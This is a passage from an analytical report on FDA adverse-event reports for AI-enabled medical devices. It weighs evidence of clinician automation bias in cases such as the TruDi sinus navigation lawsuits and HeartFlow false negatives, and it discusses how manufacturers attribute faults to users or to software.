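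The one-category rule, by contrast, leads to undercounting of user mistakes. When an event involved both a software fault and a user's mistake, the Macquarie coders had to choose one, and if they chose the software, the mistake was not counted. The 7% is therefore the share of events in which use was the main cause, and the share in which a user's mistake played some part could be considerably higher.

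## Do any reports show clinicians acting on wrong algorithm output?

Several reports describe clinicians who probably acted on wrong output, but none gives enough detail to establish automation bias. That would require showing that the output was wrong, that contrary evidence was available to the user, and that the user followed the output without weighing that evidence. The clearest account of someone trusting a machine-learning device too much comes from a patient at home, and in that case the output may have been correct.

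The 266 events that the Macquarie University team studied are a good place to start, because the team wrote a sentence or two about most of the events that harmed patients. An analyst looking for automation bias would begin with the 18 use problems.

### A normal rhythm during a heart attack

Five of the use problems involved people who recorded their own ECG with a consumer device while having a heart attack. Each time, the device reported "normal sinus rhythm", the regular beat set by the heart's natural pacemaker. The heart can keep a regular beat during a heart attack, when a blocked artery deprives part of the heart muscle of blood. The device could not detect heart attacks, as its labeling stated.

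One of the five put off going to the hospital because of the device's result. This person wrote that an artery was completely blocked and that the device "said nothing was wrong". Another may have delayed, two did not, and the report on the fifth is unclear. One of the two who did not delay called an ambulance two minutes after using the device.

These events don't meet the first condition, because the rhythm may really have been normal. Otherwise, the person who delayed care closely fits the ordinary idea of automation bias. They presumably had symptoms but gave too much weight to a reassuring result, treating a normal rhythm result as a sign that their whole heart was healthy.

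A cardiologist is unlikely to make that mistake, but clinicians can also misjudge what a device is for. In a letter to health care providers, the FDA said it was concerned that some may not know the intended use of software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It warned that using the software for anything else could lead to a wrong diagnosis and harm a patient. The Macquarie team included programs of this kind in its search but found no reports of such events.

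In the one contraindicated use by a clinician, insulin-dosing software recommended a dose of insulin together with some carbohydrate. The clinician gave the insulin without the carbohydrate, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low. Nothing in the description suggests that the recommendation was wrong, and more trust in the software would have prevented the harm.

### Wrong input, then a wrong result that somebody used

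In some of the remaining use problems, a person's mistake led the software to produce a wrong result, and a clinician then used it.

In one radiotherapy event, a user working from home on a small laptop screen during the COVID-19 pandemic accidentally clicked a function that moved the target area. Someone later reviewed and approved the plan without noticing the change, and the patient's first treatment went to the wrong place. The report mentions no harm to the patient.

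The first mistake was a slip and didn't come from trusting the software. The plan was already wrong when it reached the reviewer, who could probably have compared the target with the tumor on the scan. The reviewer may have trusted the software, trusted the colleague who prepared the plan, or looked carefully and still missed the shift. Only the first would be automation bias, and nothing in the published description makes any of these explanations more likely than the others.

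In a second radiotherapy event, somebody had incorrectly defined the calibration curve that planning software needs to work out tissue density from a CT scan. The software calculated doses that were too high, and seven patients received them. In another event, a manual override made the software treat a patient's body as water, which led to a 10% overdose.

"Use problem" is a fair label for both events, because a person's input mistake caused the wrong calculation. But the label leaves out the decision to deliver the dose, which somebody made for each patient after the software produced a wrong number. To call any of those decisions biased, an analyst would need to know whether the staff had a second calculation or some other reason to think the dose was too high.

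One of the deaths followed a similar pattern. A user examined a patient's heart with ultrasound, using their own imaging settings instead of the manufacturer's. The signals of a severe mitral valve leak did not appear on the screen, treatment was delayed, and the patient died. Nobody could determine how much the delay affected the outcome.

If the clinicians held back because the scan looked clear, they acted on misleading output. If they also discounted signs of a failing valve, they made an omission error. The scan was misleading, but the summary mentions no such signs and doesn't establish whether the clinicians relied on the scan.

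### What a single code hides

Two spinal operations show that the category gives little information about reliance. In both, a surgeon used a computer-guided system to place screws in a patient's pedicles, the short columns of bone at the back of each vertebra, and a screw ended up in the wrong position.

In one operation, the navigation system showed a different path from the one a needle had taken. The reporter suspected that the needle had changed direction as it passed through soft tissue, and attributed the mismatch to use error. The Macquarie team appears to have coded it as a use problem.

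In the other, inaccurate positioning led to a breach of the left pedicle of the fourth lumbar vertebra. According to the report, the device was working within its specifications. The team lists incorrect positioning for pedicle screws as an algorithm error, so it probably coded this event as a device problem.

The surgeons may have acted in much the same way in both cases, by believing the display and inserting the screw. The codes differ because the presumed source of the inaccuracy differs. An analyst who searched only the use problems for overreliance would find the operation with the deflected needle and miss the other. Even the code for the needle operation refers to how the surgeon handled an instrument, not how much the surgeon trusted the screen.

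Neither summary mentions any sign that the display was wrong, such as an X-ray during the operation showing the screw heading the wrong way, or bone that felt wrong under the instrument. If there was no such sign, the surgeon had no particular reason to doubt the display.

Among the device problems, the one most likely to involve automation bias by clinicians is an anonymous complaint about insulin-dosing software. The reporter said a hospital's software lowered blood sugar too aggressively, twice as fast as at other hospitals. Patients reportedly developed metabolic problems and ECG changes, some needed a breathing tube, and one died.

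If this account is accurate, it comes close to meeting all three conditions. The recommended doses were too aggressive, the staff could see the effects on their patients, and they apparently kept giving the doses. But the reporter described no specific event, and the manufacturer could not confirm that any had happened. Hospital rules may also have required nurses to follow the software, in which case the problem was hospital policy rather than the nurses' judgment. The Macquarie team coded the complaint as a software fault, which is reasonable but leaves out the staff's decisions.

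Other reports describe an algorithm error but no clinical decision based on it. In one, a coronary analysis wrongly cleared a patient, but the report does not record whether this affected care.

Reports about consumers give clearer examples of people acting on wrong results. One woman became pregnant while using a contraceptive app, and the team counts an app's wrong prediction of ovulation among the algorithm errors. Another person had a panic attack after a consumer ECG device wrongly reported atrial fibrillation. Both probably believed the output, but neither seems to have had evidence against it. A woman using an app to predict ovulation may have no other way to know the prediction is wrong.

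### When users caught the problem

In some of the 11 near misses, the software calculated an overdose of insulin or radiation, and someone caught it before the patient received it.

The dosing near misses meet the first two conditions for automation bias but clearly not the third. The number was wrong, and the user knew enough to see that, perhaps from experience with normal doses. Clinicians can therefore sometimes catch a wrong dose without help from the device. This makes it more plausible that the staff who delivered the excessive doses could have caught them too, though a 10% overdose is much harder to spot than a tenfold one.

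A near miss is reported only if someone notices the problem, so all 11 near misses are by definition cases where someone caught it. Comparing them with the handful of possible failures therefore doesn't show that clinicians usually catch errors.

### The TruDi navigation system

The reports that attracted the most attention are more recent than the Macquarie sample. They concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning.

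Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found that the FDA received eight reports in the roughly three years before that change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in events where the system allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about the position of their instruments.

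Reuters reports that fluid from around the brain leaked from one patient's nose and that a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. All of these reports are unconfirmed.

#### What the before-and-after count can support

Reports became roughly nine times as frequent, rising from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years). Several things besides machine learning could have contributed to the increase.

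The most obvious explanation for the increase in reports is wider use. Nobody has published the number of TruDi operations in each period, and a new product that sells well will be the subject of more reports even if it gets no worse. One of the eight earlier reports involved an injury, as did about a tenth of the later ones, so harmless and harmful events seem to have increased together. Both wider use and a decline in the device's accuracy would produce that pattern.

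Acclarent also recalled faulty instruments soon after it promoted the new AI features on Twitter in October 2021. The recall began on 12 November and covered 1,543 suction instruments that the company had calibrated incorrectly, according to RegDataLab (2021), a website that republishes FDA data. The instruments might not meet the system's accuracy specification, and the possible harms included damage to the carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain. If the lot numbers encode dates, as they appear to, some of these instruments dated from 2019. The fault would then be older than the AI features, but reports about it could easily have arrived after them.

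A second recall confirms that the display itself could be wrong. With one version of the software, the screen showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the cause as "Software Design Change". It doesn't mention AI, so it's unclear whether the design change involved it. Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with the system until they had updated the software, and to report any adverse reactions. That request may have led to further reports.

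The FDA presumes that a malfunction that has injured someone will do so again, which can also increase the number of reports. A few serious injuries from misplaced icons could have made many harmless position errors reportable.

Position errors are also a familiar complaint about sinus navigation systems in general. For 2018 to 2022, MAUDE contains 1,565 reports about these systems, describing 1,857 adverse events. Imprecision accounted for 427 of the events. Only 23 were complications for patients, and 14 of those were leaks of the fluid around the brain. So surgeons and manufacturers had already reported injuries like TruDi's with navigation systems.

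#### Could machine learning have misplaced the instrument?

The way TruDi works gives a further reason for caution. The FDA's July 2023 clearance document for version 3, which Innolitics republishes, explains how the system finds an instrument:

1. A pad creates a magnetic field around the patient's head.
2. The field induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the system calculates the tip's position from it.
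3. The software matches the patient's head to a CT or MR scan taken before the operation.
4. An icon on the scan shows the surgeon where the tip is, while a tracker on the forehead compensates for head movements.

None of these steps obviously needs machine learning, and the previous version used the same tracking technology. Reuters reports that the machine-learning part of the software identifies segments of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. If the icon is in the wrong place, poor calibration or a poor match with the scan therefore seems a more likely cause than the machine learning.

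Machine learning could still mislead a surgeon about position indirectly, even if the tracking were perfect. If the software marked the edge of the sinus a few millimeters too far out, the icon would be correct, but the surgeon would think the instrument was still inside the sinus when it had already reached the wall. A report that the system "misinformed" a surgeon about location could describe either this error or a tracking error.

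#### The lawsuits

The two stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, have sued in Texas. The same surgeon used TruDi to operate on both, on Ralph in June 2022 and on Fernihough in May 2023. Each had a sinuplasty, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a blocked sinus.

Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent knew or should have known that the AI made the system inconsistent and inaccurate. According to her complaint, the company wanted AI partly as a marketing tool and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. She also alleges that the surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify the allegations, including the alleged warning.

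Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and argues that it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. The clearance document lists another company, Biosense Webster, as the applicant. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that no credible evidence connects TruDi or its AI with any injury. It says the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system "was in use" when something went wrong.

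A report alone cannot establish a cause, as Integra says, but Integra understates what the reports contain. Most of the reports about injuries specifically allege that the system gave the surgeon wrong information.

Both cases were still pending in February 2026. That month, Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Fort Worth had urged the two sides in a suit over AI-guided surgical tools to settle a dispute about evidence themselves. The notice doesn't name the case, but Fernihough sued in that court and the description matches her case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026), created in June, still describes her claims as allegations.

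### Heart monitors and fetal scans

Reuters also found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. The monitors use an algorithm to reduce false alerts. Medtronic acknowledges that the algorithm can also misclassify real abnormalities.

Clinic staff would commit an omission error if a patient reported fainting spells and they did nothing because the monitor had sent no alert. None of the 16 reports mentions an injury, and nothing in Reuters' account suggests that a clinician ignored symptoms in this way.

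It is also unclear how often the monitors were wrong. Medtronic reviewed all 16 episodes and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed others to data display problems or, in its reports to the FDA, to "user confusion". It declined to explain every incident fully.

The last report concerns Sonio Detect, a program that helps analyze ultrasound images of fetuses. Whoever filed it complained that the program's algorithm was faulty and mislabeled parts of the fetus's body. Reuters dates the report to June 2025 in the article's text but to June 2022 in a highlighted quotation. Samsung Medison, which owns the program, said the report "does not indicate any safety issue".

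The report doesn't mention patient harm. The reporter evidently recognized that the labels were wrong, so the case is closer to the near misses than to automation bias. Someone trained to read these scans can check a label against its image, which is much easier than working out whether a monitor should have sent an alert.

### Results of the three-part test

The table applies the test to the main cases. "Not stated" means that the published account does not settle the question.

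| Event | Category | Was the output wrong? | Was there contrary evidence? | Did the user follow the output without weighing it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home ECG during a heart attack (five consumers) | Use problem | Possibly not, as the rhythm may have been normal | Probably, from symptoms | One apparently did; two did not; two unclear |
| Insulin given without carbohydrate | Use problem | No sign of it | Not stated | No, the clinician followed half of it |
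| Radiotherapy target moved by accident | Use problem | Yes, after the user's slip | Probably, on the scan | Reviewer missed the error; reason not stated |
| Radiotherapy overdose in seven patients | Use problem | Yes, after wrong input | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ultrasound that did not show a valve leak | Use problem | Yes, after the user changed settings | Not stated | Not stated |
| Misplaced screw after a needle changed direction | Use problem | Probably | Not stated | Not stated |
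| Misplaced screw in the fourth lumbar vertebra | Device problem | Unclear, as the device was within specifications | Not stated | Not stated |
| Aggressive insulin dosing | Device problem | Yes, according to the reporter | Apparently, from patients' reactions | Implied, but with no specific event |
| Overdoses caught in time | Near miss | Yes | Yes | No |
| TruDi injuries | Not coded | Alleged in most | Not stated | Not stated |
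| Medtronic heart monitors (16 reports) | Not coded | Once, according to the company | Not stated | No sign of it |
| Sonio Detect | Not coded | Yes, according to the reporter | Yes, in the image | No sign of it |

No row has a clear yes in all three columns. The second condition is the one most often without a clear yes, and the TruDi cases show why it is hard to judge.

### When is it reasonable to follow a navigation display?

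Surgeons use navigation because they cannot see everything they need to. The sphenoid sinus, where Ralph's surgeon was working, lies deep in the skull next to the carotid arteries. Navigation would be of little use to a surgeon who believed the display only with independent proof. Following the display is therefore normal and reasonable, and it isn't bias just because the display turns out to be wrong.

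How far a surgeon should trust the display depends partly on its accuracy. TruDi's specification is 2 millimeters, measured as a root mean square, an average that gives extra weight to large errors. Some individual errors can therefore be larger than 2 millimeters. In the company's simulated operations with version 3, the root mean square error was 1.2 millimeters. A surgeon can reasonably carry on if the display puts the instrument 10 millimeters from an artery, but if it shows a gap of 2 millimeters, relying on the display alone means trusting it beyond its stated accuracy, even if it is working perfectly.

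The other consideration is what else the surgeon could see or feel. Imagine that the display is wrong by 6 millimeters in three operations:

- In one, the surgeon touches a familiar landmark, sees the icon land on the same spot in the scan, and continues. The error appears only deeper in the head, where nothing contradicts the display. This is reasonable reliance, even if the patient has a stroke.
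- In another, the camera in the patient's nose shows a structure that should not be there if the display is right. The surgeon glances at it, decides that the computer must know better, and continues. This is automation bias.
- In the third, the surgeon skips the landmark check, which would have exposed the error.

The third operation is the hardest to classify. The surgeon could easily have obtained the evidence but didn't have it yet. Skipping the check may have been careless, and may well have resulted from too much trust in the system. But the surgeon never faced a conflict between the display and something else, as the physician with an unread ECG tracing on the same sheet did. On a strict reading of the second condition, the operation doesn't count, though a researcher studying complacency more broadly would have good reason to include it.

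Acclarent's 2021 recall notice relied on this kind of vigilance, listing the injuries that could follow "if the surgeon does not detect the accuracy error". That treats the surgeon as the last safeguard against a badly calibrated instrument, but surgeons can detect an error only if it conflicts with something else they can see.

Ralph's lawyers did not know at first what had gone wrong. Before suing Acclarent, she asked a court for permission to question the company. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Justice Walker, 2024) lists the three explanations Ralph wanted to investigate. The surgeon might have been negligent, including in how he used the device. The doctor responsible for monitoring her nerves during the operation might have misread the signals or failed to pass on information. The navigation device might have been defective, particularly because of its AI.

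Her lawyer told the court that the evidence so far was inconclusive. The lawyer said that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", and that the monitoring company's representative had indicated that its equipment seemed to be working properly.

Those statements fit more than one explanation. The surgeon might not have known the artery was close because the display was wrong and nothing else gave a warning, because they overlooked a warning in the camera image, or because they misread an accurate display. If the nerve monitoring worked and raised no alarm, the surgeon had one less reason for doubt. That slightly favors reasonable reliance, but only if the monitoring could have detected the danger.

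The appeals court refused the request in June 2024 because Ralph had not shown that the benefit of questioning the company before a lawsuit outweighed the burden on the company. Yeary (2024), on a drug and device litigation blog, welcomed the decision and argued that plaintiffs should have to sue before they can compel a company to disclose information. Ralph did sue, but a protective order now covers the surgeon's records, and Reuters could not review them.

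The surgeon's account may also be biased. He had been a consultant for Acclarent since 2014, and the company paid him more than $550,000 through 2024, including at least $135,000 for work related to TruDi.

If the surgeon warned the company about problems with the AI, as Fernihough alleges, he had a general reason to be careful with the system, but not necessarily evidence that the display was wrong during a particular operation. A surgeon who knows that a display is sometimes wrong, but sees no sign of an error during an operation, can reasonably check it against a landmark and carry on. Neither Reuters' account nor the court's opinion mentions whether this surgeon made such a check in either operation.

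## Who decides whether the user or the software was at fault?

For most device reports, the manufacturer investigates its own product and reports a cause to the FDA. The TruDi lawsuits are unusual because a judge or jury may end up deciding what went wrong.

Manufacturers filed 241 of the 266 reports (91%) in the Macquarie study. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory professionals, puts manufacturers' share of all MAUDE reports at more than 95%. The Macquarie team could not independently verify the reports or determine root causes, so its split between use problems and device problems mostly reflects what manufacturers concluded.

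Manufacturers of other devices often name no cause. KFF Health News reviewed more than 4,500 reports about Thoratec heart pumps, and in nearly 90% of them the company said it had found no problem with the device or with how people used it. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* of summary reports, which can each cover several events. Of those reports, 57% described an event "without identified device or use problem".

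### Two readings of "use error"

The Macquarie team suspected that some manufacturers blamed users too readily and dismissed the device's part in what happened. It quoted companies saying that their software "functioned as designed", or that inaccurate scans "may be attributed to training or improper scanning of the patient". One company stated that its device probably had not malfunctioned or contributed to the event.

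The objection is a good one, because a device that "functioned as designed" did not malfunction but may still have been badly designed. In two reports, a manufacturer of radiotherapy planning software also wrote that the device worked as designed, but added that "usability improvements will be considered" to prevent similar errors. That is a weak commitment, but in making it the manufacturer accepted that a different design might have helped. The team acknowledged that other manufacturers may have made improvements without mentioning them in MAUDE.

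Babic and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake. After reading narratives in their larger set of reports, they concluded that many events coded as algorithm malfunctions were errors by technicians or analysts, though they don't say how many. They also criticize MAUDE for not tracking such errors or how they relate to the device.

They illustrate the problem with an imagined program that gives a patient's risk of diabetes as log odds, the logarithm of the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it. Most people would struggle to turn that into a probability, so doctors could often get the diagnosis wrong even if the algorithm worked perfectly. But this example supports the Macquarie team's argument at least as well, because the manufacturer could fix the problem by showing a percentage.

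Both readings depend heavily on the manufacturer's narrative. When a report has the event type "malfunction" but the narrative blames a person, Babic and colleagues tend to believe the narrative, while the Macquarie team is more suspicious of it. A use-error finding is convenient for a manufacturer, since a malfunction can lead to a recall, a lawsuit and a duty to report similar events. But the manufacturer may have logs and engineering knowledge that the hospital lacks. Babic and colleagues would like independent investigations of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report.

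### The HeartFlow false negative

One of the main examples concerns HeartFlow, which simulates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. In January 2019, a hospital patient's HeartFlow analysis came back negative. The patient later developed serious chest pain and had another CT scan, which led doctors to recognize the first result as a false negative. They urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterization, a procedure in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart or its arteries. The report's event type was "injury". HeartFlow investigated and concluded that an analyst had made a mistake and that the software was not to blame.

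The word "analyst" could easily suggest someone at the hospital. King's College London's *HeartFlow Technical Evaluation*, written in 2015 for the body that advises England's health service on new technology, explains who does what:

1. A clinician uploads the patient's CT scan to HeartFlow's servers.
2. The company checks the scan's quality and analyzes it. Most of the analysis is automated, but an analyst can edit any part by hand, and the edits can change the result.
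3. A trained clinician reviews the result alongside the original CT images, the patient's history and symptoms, and other tests before deciding on treatment.

The analyst helps produce the output that the clinician relies on. If the analyst draws an artery wall in the wrong place, the clinician receives a wrong number, just as if the software had drawn it there.

Babic and colleagues discuss the case as an example of user error, and argue that "injury" was an inaccurate event type because the device itself did not cause the harm. That is hard to accept if the analyst worked for HeartFlow, as the 2015 description implies, because the hospital had ordered an analysis and the analysis was wrong. Even if the analyst counts as a user, "injury" is defensible, since reportable injuries include those that involve user error.

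HeartFlow's finding is also not evidence for or against automation bias. The clinician who received the negative result may or may not have had good reason to doubt it, such as a visible narrowing on the scan. The published account mentions no such reason.

#### Did the Macquarie team code the same event?

The Macquarie team describes a similar false negative and codes it as an algorithm error. The device estimated fractional flow reserve, which compares the blood pressure beyond a narrowing with the pressure before it. A value of 1 means no loss of pressure, and doctors generally take 0.80 or less as a sign that the narrowing is depriving the heart muscle of blood. The patient had had a heart attack involving two arteries:

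| Artery | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Left anterior descending | 0.83 | Below 0.50 |
| Diagonal | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The patient then had further tests and an emergency procedure to open the arteries.

Ordinary variation probably doesn't explain the difference. In the one reproducibility study that King's College London found, repeated analyses mostly agreed to within 0.08, although few of the arteries in that study had serious narrowings. Here the values fell by more than 0.33 and by 0.18. Unless the arteries had changed between the two analyses, something went badly wrong in the first one. The numbers cannot show whether the software or an analyst was responsible.

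This may be the HeartFlow report from January 2019, but the published accounts are not enough to tell. Both involve a false negative from the same kind of product, followed by urgent treatment, and the date falls within the period that the Macquarie team searched. However, the Macquarie article gives no date or report number for its event and doesn't mention an analyst. Babic and colleagues give no flow values and don't mention a heart attack. The data from Babic and colleagues include 101 reports under this product code, seven of them filed as injuries, so the two accounts could easily describe different patients with similar cases.

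If it is the same report, the Macquarie team blamed the algorithm for an error that the manufacturer blamed on a person. The team might have regarded the analyst as part of the product, or the manufacturer might have added its finding in a supplement that the team didn't see. If there were two events, two very similar failures were attributed to different causes, perhaps only because one investigation found or recorded more than the other.

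The hospital's decision to order the analysis could also have contributed. According to the 2015 evaluation, nobody had established that the product was safe and effective for patients within 30 days of a heart attack. The Macquarie summary doesn't say how recent the patient's heart attack was. If it was within that period, a coder could reasonably have called the event a use problem.

### Glucose meters and heart monitors

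The reports on DarioHealth's glucose meter support Babic and colleagues better, because some users agreed with the company. One user told the company that the test strips had expired. In another report, the company wrote that "the user realized that it was his own mistake" and concluded that there had been misuse.

One other user refused to troubleshoot the meter with the company's representatives, and the company wrote that it did not have enough information to investigate. Another never responded to the company's repeated attempts at contact.

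Even a user's admission of error doesn't rule out a design problem. Someone who uses an expired strip has made a mistake, but an app with access to the expiry date could have warned them. It is unclear from the passages Babic and colleagues quote whether the app gave such a warning.

The product also had at least one software fault. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Dario Blood Glucose Monitoring System* (2019) covers three versions of the Android app that could record a single blood glucose reading twice. The agency attributed the fault to "software change control", the way the company managed changes to its code. The fault has no obvious connection with expired strips, but a user who complained about a duplicate reading before the company found the bug could easily have seemed confused.

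Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the incidents involving its heart monitors, but it told Reuters that data display problems caused some. If these were the same incidents, both explanations could be true, because a poor display is a common cause of confusion. But "user confusion" directs attention to the clinic's staff rather than to Medtronic's display.

### How causes changed after an investigation

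In Sweden, manufacturers must investigate incidents that health professionals report about health IT. *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden* compared the reporters' descriptions of 37 incidents with the manufacturers' conclusions. This small study allows a rough test of whether manufacturers simply shift blame to users. If they do, their investigations should change technical causes to human ones much more often than the reverse.

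From the reporters' descriptions, the researchers attributed 28 incidents to technical factors and eight to human factors, with one unclear. After the investigations, the totals were 24 technical and 10 human, with one incident counted in both. Another four had too little information to classify.

The totals changed only slightly, but many individual incidents switched sides:

| Before the investigation | After the investigation | Incidents |
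|---|---|---|
| Technical | Technical | 17 |
| Technical | Human | 8 |
| Technical | Not enough information | 3 |
| Human | Technical | 6 |
| Human | Both | 1 |
| Human | Not enough information | 1 |
| Unclear | Human | 1 |

None of the eight incidents that first looked like human error remained classified as purely human error. In one, staff had sent a summary containing another patient's information, apparently by mistake, but the manufacturer found that its software had mixed up the messages.

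Manufacturers therefore accepted a technical cause about as often as they replaced one with a human cause, which counts against the idea that they always blame the user. The classifications probably changed because the text had changed, not because coders disagreed. Two people reading the same text usually reached the same answer, with a kappa for this classification of 0.86 before the investigation and 0.85 after.

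The sample is small, none of the incidents came from the FDA's system, and the study did not check whether the manufacturers were right. The "human" category may also include errors by people other than clinicians. In three of the eight incidents that moved from technical to human, the researchers classified the problem itself as system configuration, so the person at fault may have been whoever set up the software. Like HeartFlow's analyst, that person affects the output before any clinician sees it.

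### Poor interface or careless user?

One of the Swedish incidents shows why "working as intended" is an incomplete answer. Staff thought information was missing from a patient's record, but the system was withholding it by default to comply with data protection law. The software had no bug, and the staff had no obvious reason to know about the setting. A short notice on the screen might have prevented the incident.

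Someone explaining a use error in terms of design would accept that the user made a mistake, then ask why it was easy to make, what the user could see at the time, whether the software made the mistake obvious afterwards, and whether the manufacturer could have foreseen it.

In the radiotherapy case, somebody working at home on a small laptop accidentally moved the target area in the plan. An investigator would want to know why a stray click could move the target and whether the software asked for confirmation. The colleague who approved the plan might have caught the error if the software had highlighted what had changed since the last version. The investigator would also want to know whether the manufacturer had tested the program on a small screen or told customers not to use one.

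The same questions apply to a less dramatic event in the Macquarie study. The planning software calculated the wrong dose because its model of the treatment couch had a different density from the real one. The report attributed this to the use of a couch that nobody had validated. That may be fair, but an investigator should still ask whether the software clearly showed which couch model it was using.

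The accidental click could fit either of two FDA problem codes, "Inadequate User Interface" or "Use of Incorrect Control/Treatment Settings". The FDA's counts for radiotherapy planning systems include four reports under each. The IMDRF guide is not meant to cover every such choice and tells reporters to apply medical judgment and common sense, so a manufacturer and a hospital could choose different codes.

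Several kinds of evidence could help to separate a poor interface from a careless user:

| Evidence | Suggests a poor interface | Suggests a careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Other users' experience | Many trained people make the same mistake | One person makes it repeatedly and colleagues rarely do |
| The software's log | One click made the change, with no message | The user dismissed a clear and specific warning |
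| A test under similar conditions | Typical users repeat the mistake | Typical users avoid or notice it |
| Training and instructions | The instructions omit the step or contradict the screen | The user knew about the step and skipped it |
| A later redesign | The mistake becomes rarer without new training | The mistake remains just as common |

None of these is decisive alone. A user who dismisses a clear warning may look careless, but less so if the program had shown a hundred false warnings that week.

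The radiotherapy reports contain a little evidence of the first kind. In another event, a patient had skin burns after a physician mistakenly added a "bubble" outside the tumor. The Macquarie team's list of harms includes two users who accidentally altered the target, apparently this physician and the person with the laptop. If both used the same program, its interface is more likely to have been at fault. But the sample includes three radiotherapy planning devices, and the article doesn't specify which one either of them used. There is also no count of how many other people used the same controls without trouble.

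## How well do the reports reveal software defects?

Faulty software is easier to find in device reports than clinicians' misplaced trust, but the reports still miss many defects. In two studies that also looked at recalls, about two-thirds of the recalled AI devices had no matching report in MAUDE. Most reported defects are the kind one person can notice in a single case.

### Why the samples differ so much

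Several teams have searched MAUDE for AI devices since the Macquarie study, with very different totals. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found 489 events. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, counted more than 1,460. The table sets these beside three samples that earlier sections drew on:

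| Sample | Reports or events | Devices covered | Matching method | Period of reports | Filed as malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macquarie University | 266 | 508, from journal articles and a radiology database | Approval number, name and hand search, then a check of each device | January 2015 to October 2021 | 89% |
| Babic and colleagues | 943 | 823, cleared 2010 to 2023 | FDA clearance files linked to reports | 2010 to 2023 | 91% |
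| Lin and colleagues | 489 | 691, cleared 1995 to July 2023 | Clearance or approval number | Up to 3 November 2024 | 94% |
| Mitra and colleagues | Over 1,460 | Machine-learning devices authorized by the FDA | Automated extraction from public data | 2015 to 2024 | About 92% |
| Reuters | At least 1,401 | 1,357 on the FDA's AI list | Not described | 2021 to October 2025 | Not given |

Some of the differences are easy to explain. The FDA's list of AI devices roughly doubled after 2022, so Reuters had far more devices to look for than the earlier teams. Unlike Babic's team, the Macquarie team left out most glucose meters.

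The gap between Lin's total and Babic's is more surprising. Lin and colleagues considered devices cleared as early as 1995 and reports filed as late as November 2024, yet found about half as many reports as Babic and colleagues. Lin's team probably included DarioHealth's glucose meter, because one recall on their list is for duplicate logging of a blood glucose reading, the fault that led to Dario's 2019 recall. But Babic and colleagues have 42 injury reports for that meter alone, while Lin and colleagues have 30 injuries for all devices.

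The most likely reason is that one product can have several FDA clearances. Lin and colleagues worked with individual clearances and acknowledge that this may miss earlier or later clearances for the same device. Reports filed under those clearance numbers would not be counted.

#### A few products supply most of the reports

Babic's dataset covers 823 devices, but two products account for 594 (63%) of its 943 reports. Dario's meter accounts for 275. The other 319 concern a Biomerieux laboratory instrument that identifies microorganisms by comparing a sample's mass spectrum with a library of known profiles. Most of these 319 reports describe misidentified microorganisms, and gaps in the library seem to explain many of the errors.

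Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, which is inconsistent with their table of product codes. The four largest codes contain 776 reports, or 82%, so no four devices could account for more than that. It takes twelve codes to pass 98%. They may have meant, for example, the share of devices with fewer than five reports.

The corrected figure is still high enough to matter. Any average over this dataset mostly reflects a microbiology instrument and a glucose meter, so readers can learn very little from it about programs that read scans.

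### How many reports concern the algorithm?

A report about an AI device may have nothing to do with its AI. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) sorted 429 reports into three groups: potentially related to AI, unlikely to be related to AI, and containing too little information to tell.

They judged 108 reports (25.2%) potentially related to AI and 173 (40.3%) unlikely to be. The remaining 148 (34.5%) did not contain enough information to tell. If AI contributed to all 148, the related share would be about 60%. The share could also be lower than 25%, because the AI may have been working properly in some of the reports judged "potentially related".

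Two other counts are lower because they measure something narrower:

| Sample | What the count includes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Handley and colleagues | AI potentially contributed | 108 of 429 (25%) |
| Macquarie University | Main cause was an algorithm error | 25 of 266 (9%) |
| Reuters | Report mentions problems with software, algorithms or programming | At least 115 of 1,401 (8%) |

The Reuters count depends on what people chose to write in their reports. The complaint that an AI program "wrongly labels fetal structures" is obviously about software. A software problem may also have caused a glucose reading that was too high, but someone who reports only the reading has not given a cause. The 115 reports are therefore a minimum for complaints about software, and they can't be used to estimate how many of the other 1,286 involved a bug.

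### Defects that one person can see

The software defects that reach MAUDE tend to be immediately obvious to the user, without any statistical analysis. For example, a program crashes, a scan stops halfway, or a meter gives a reading that a second test contradicts.

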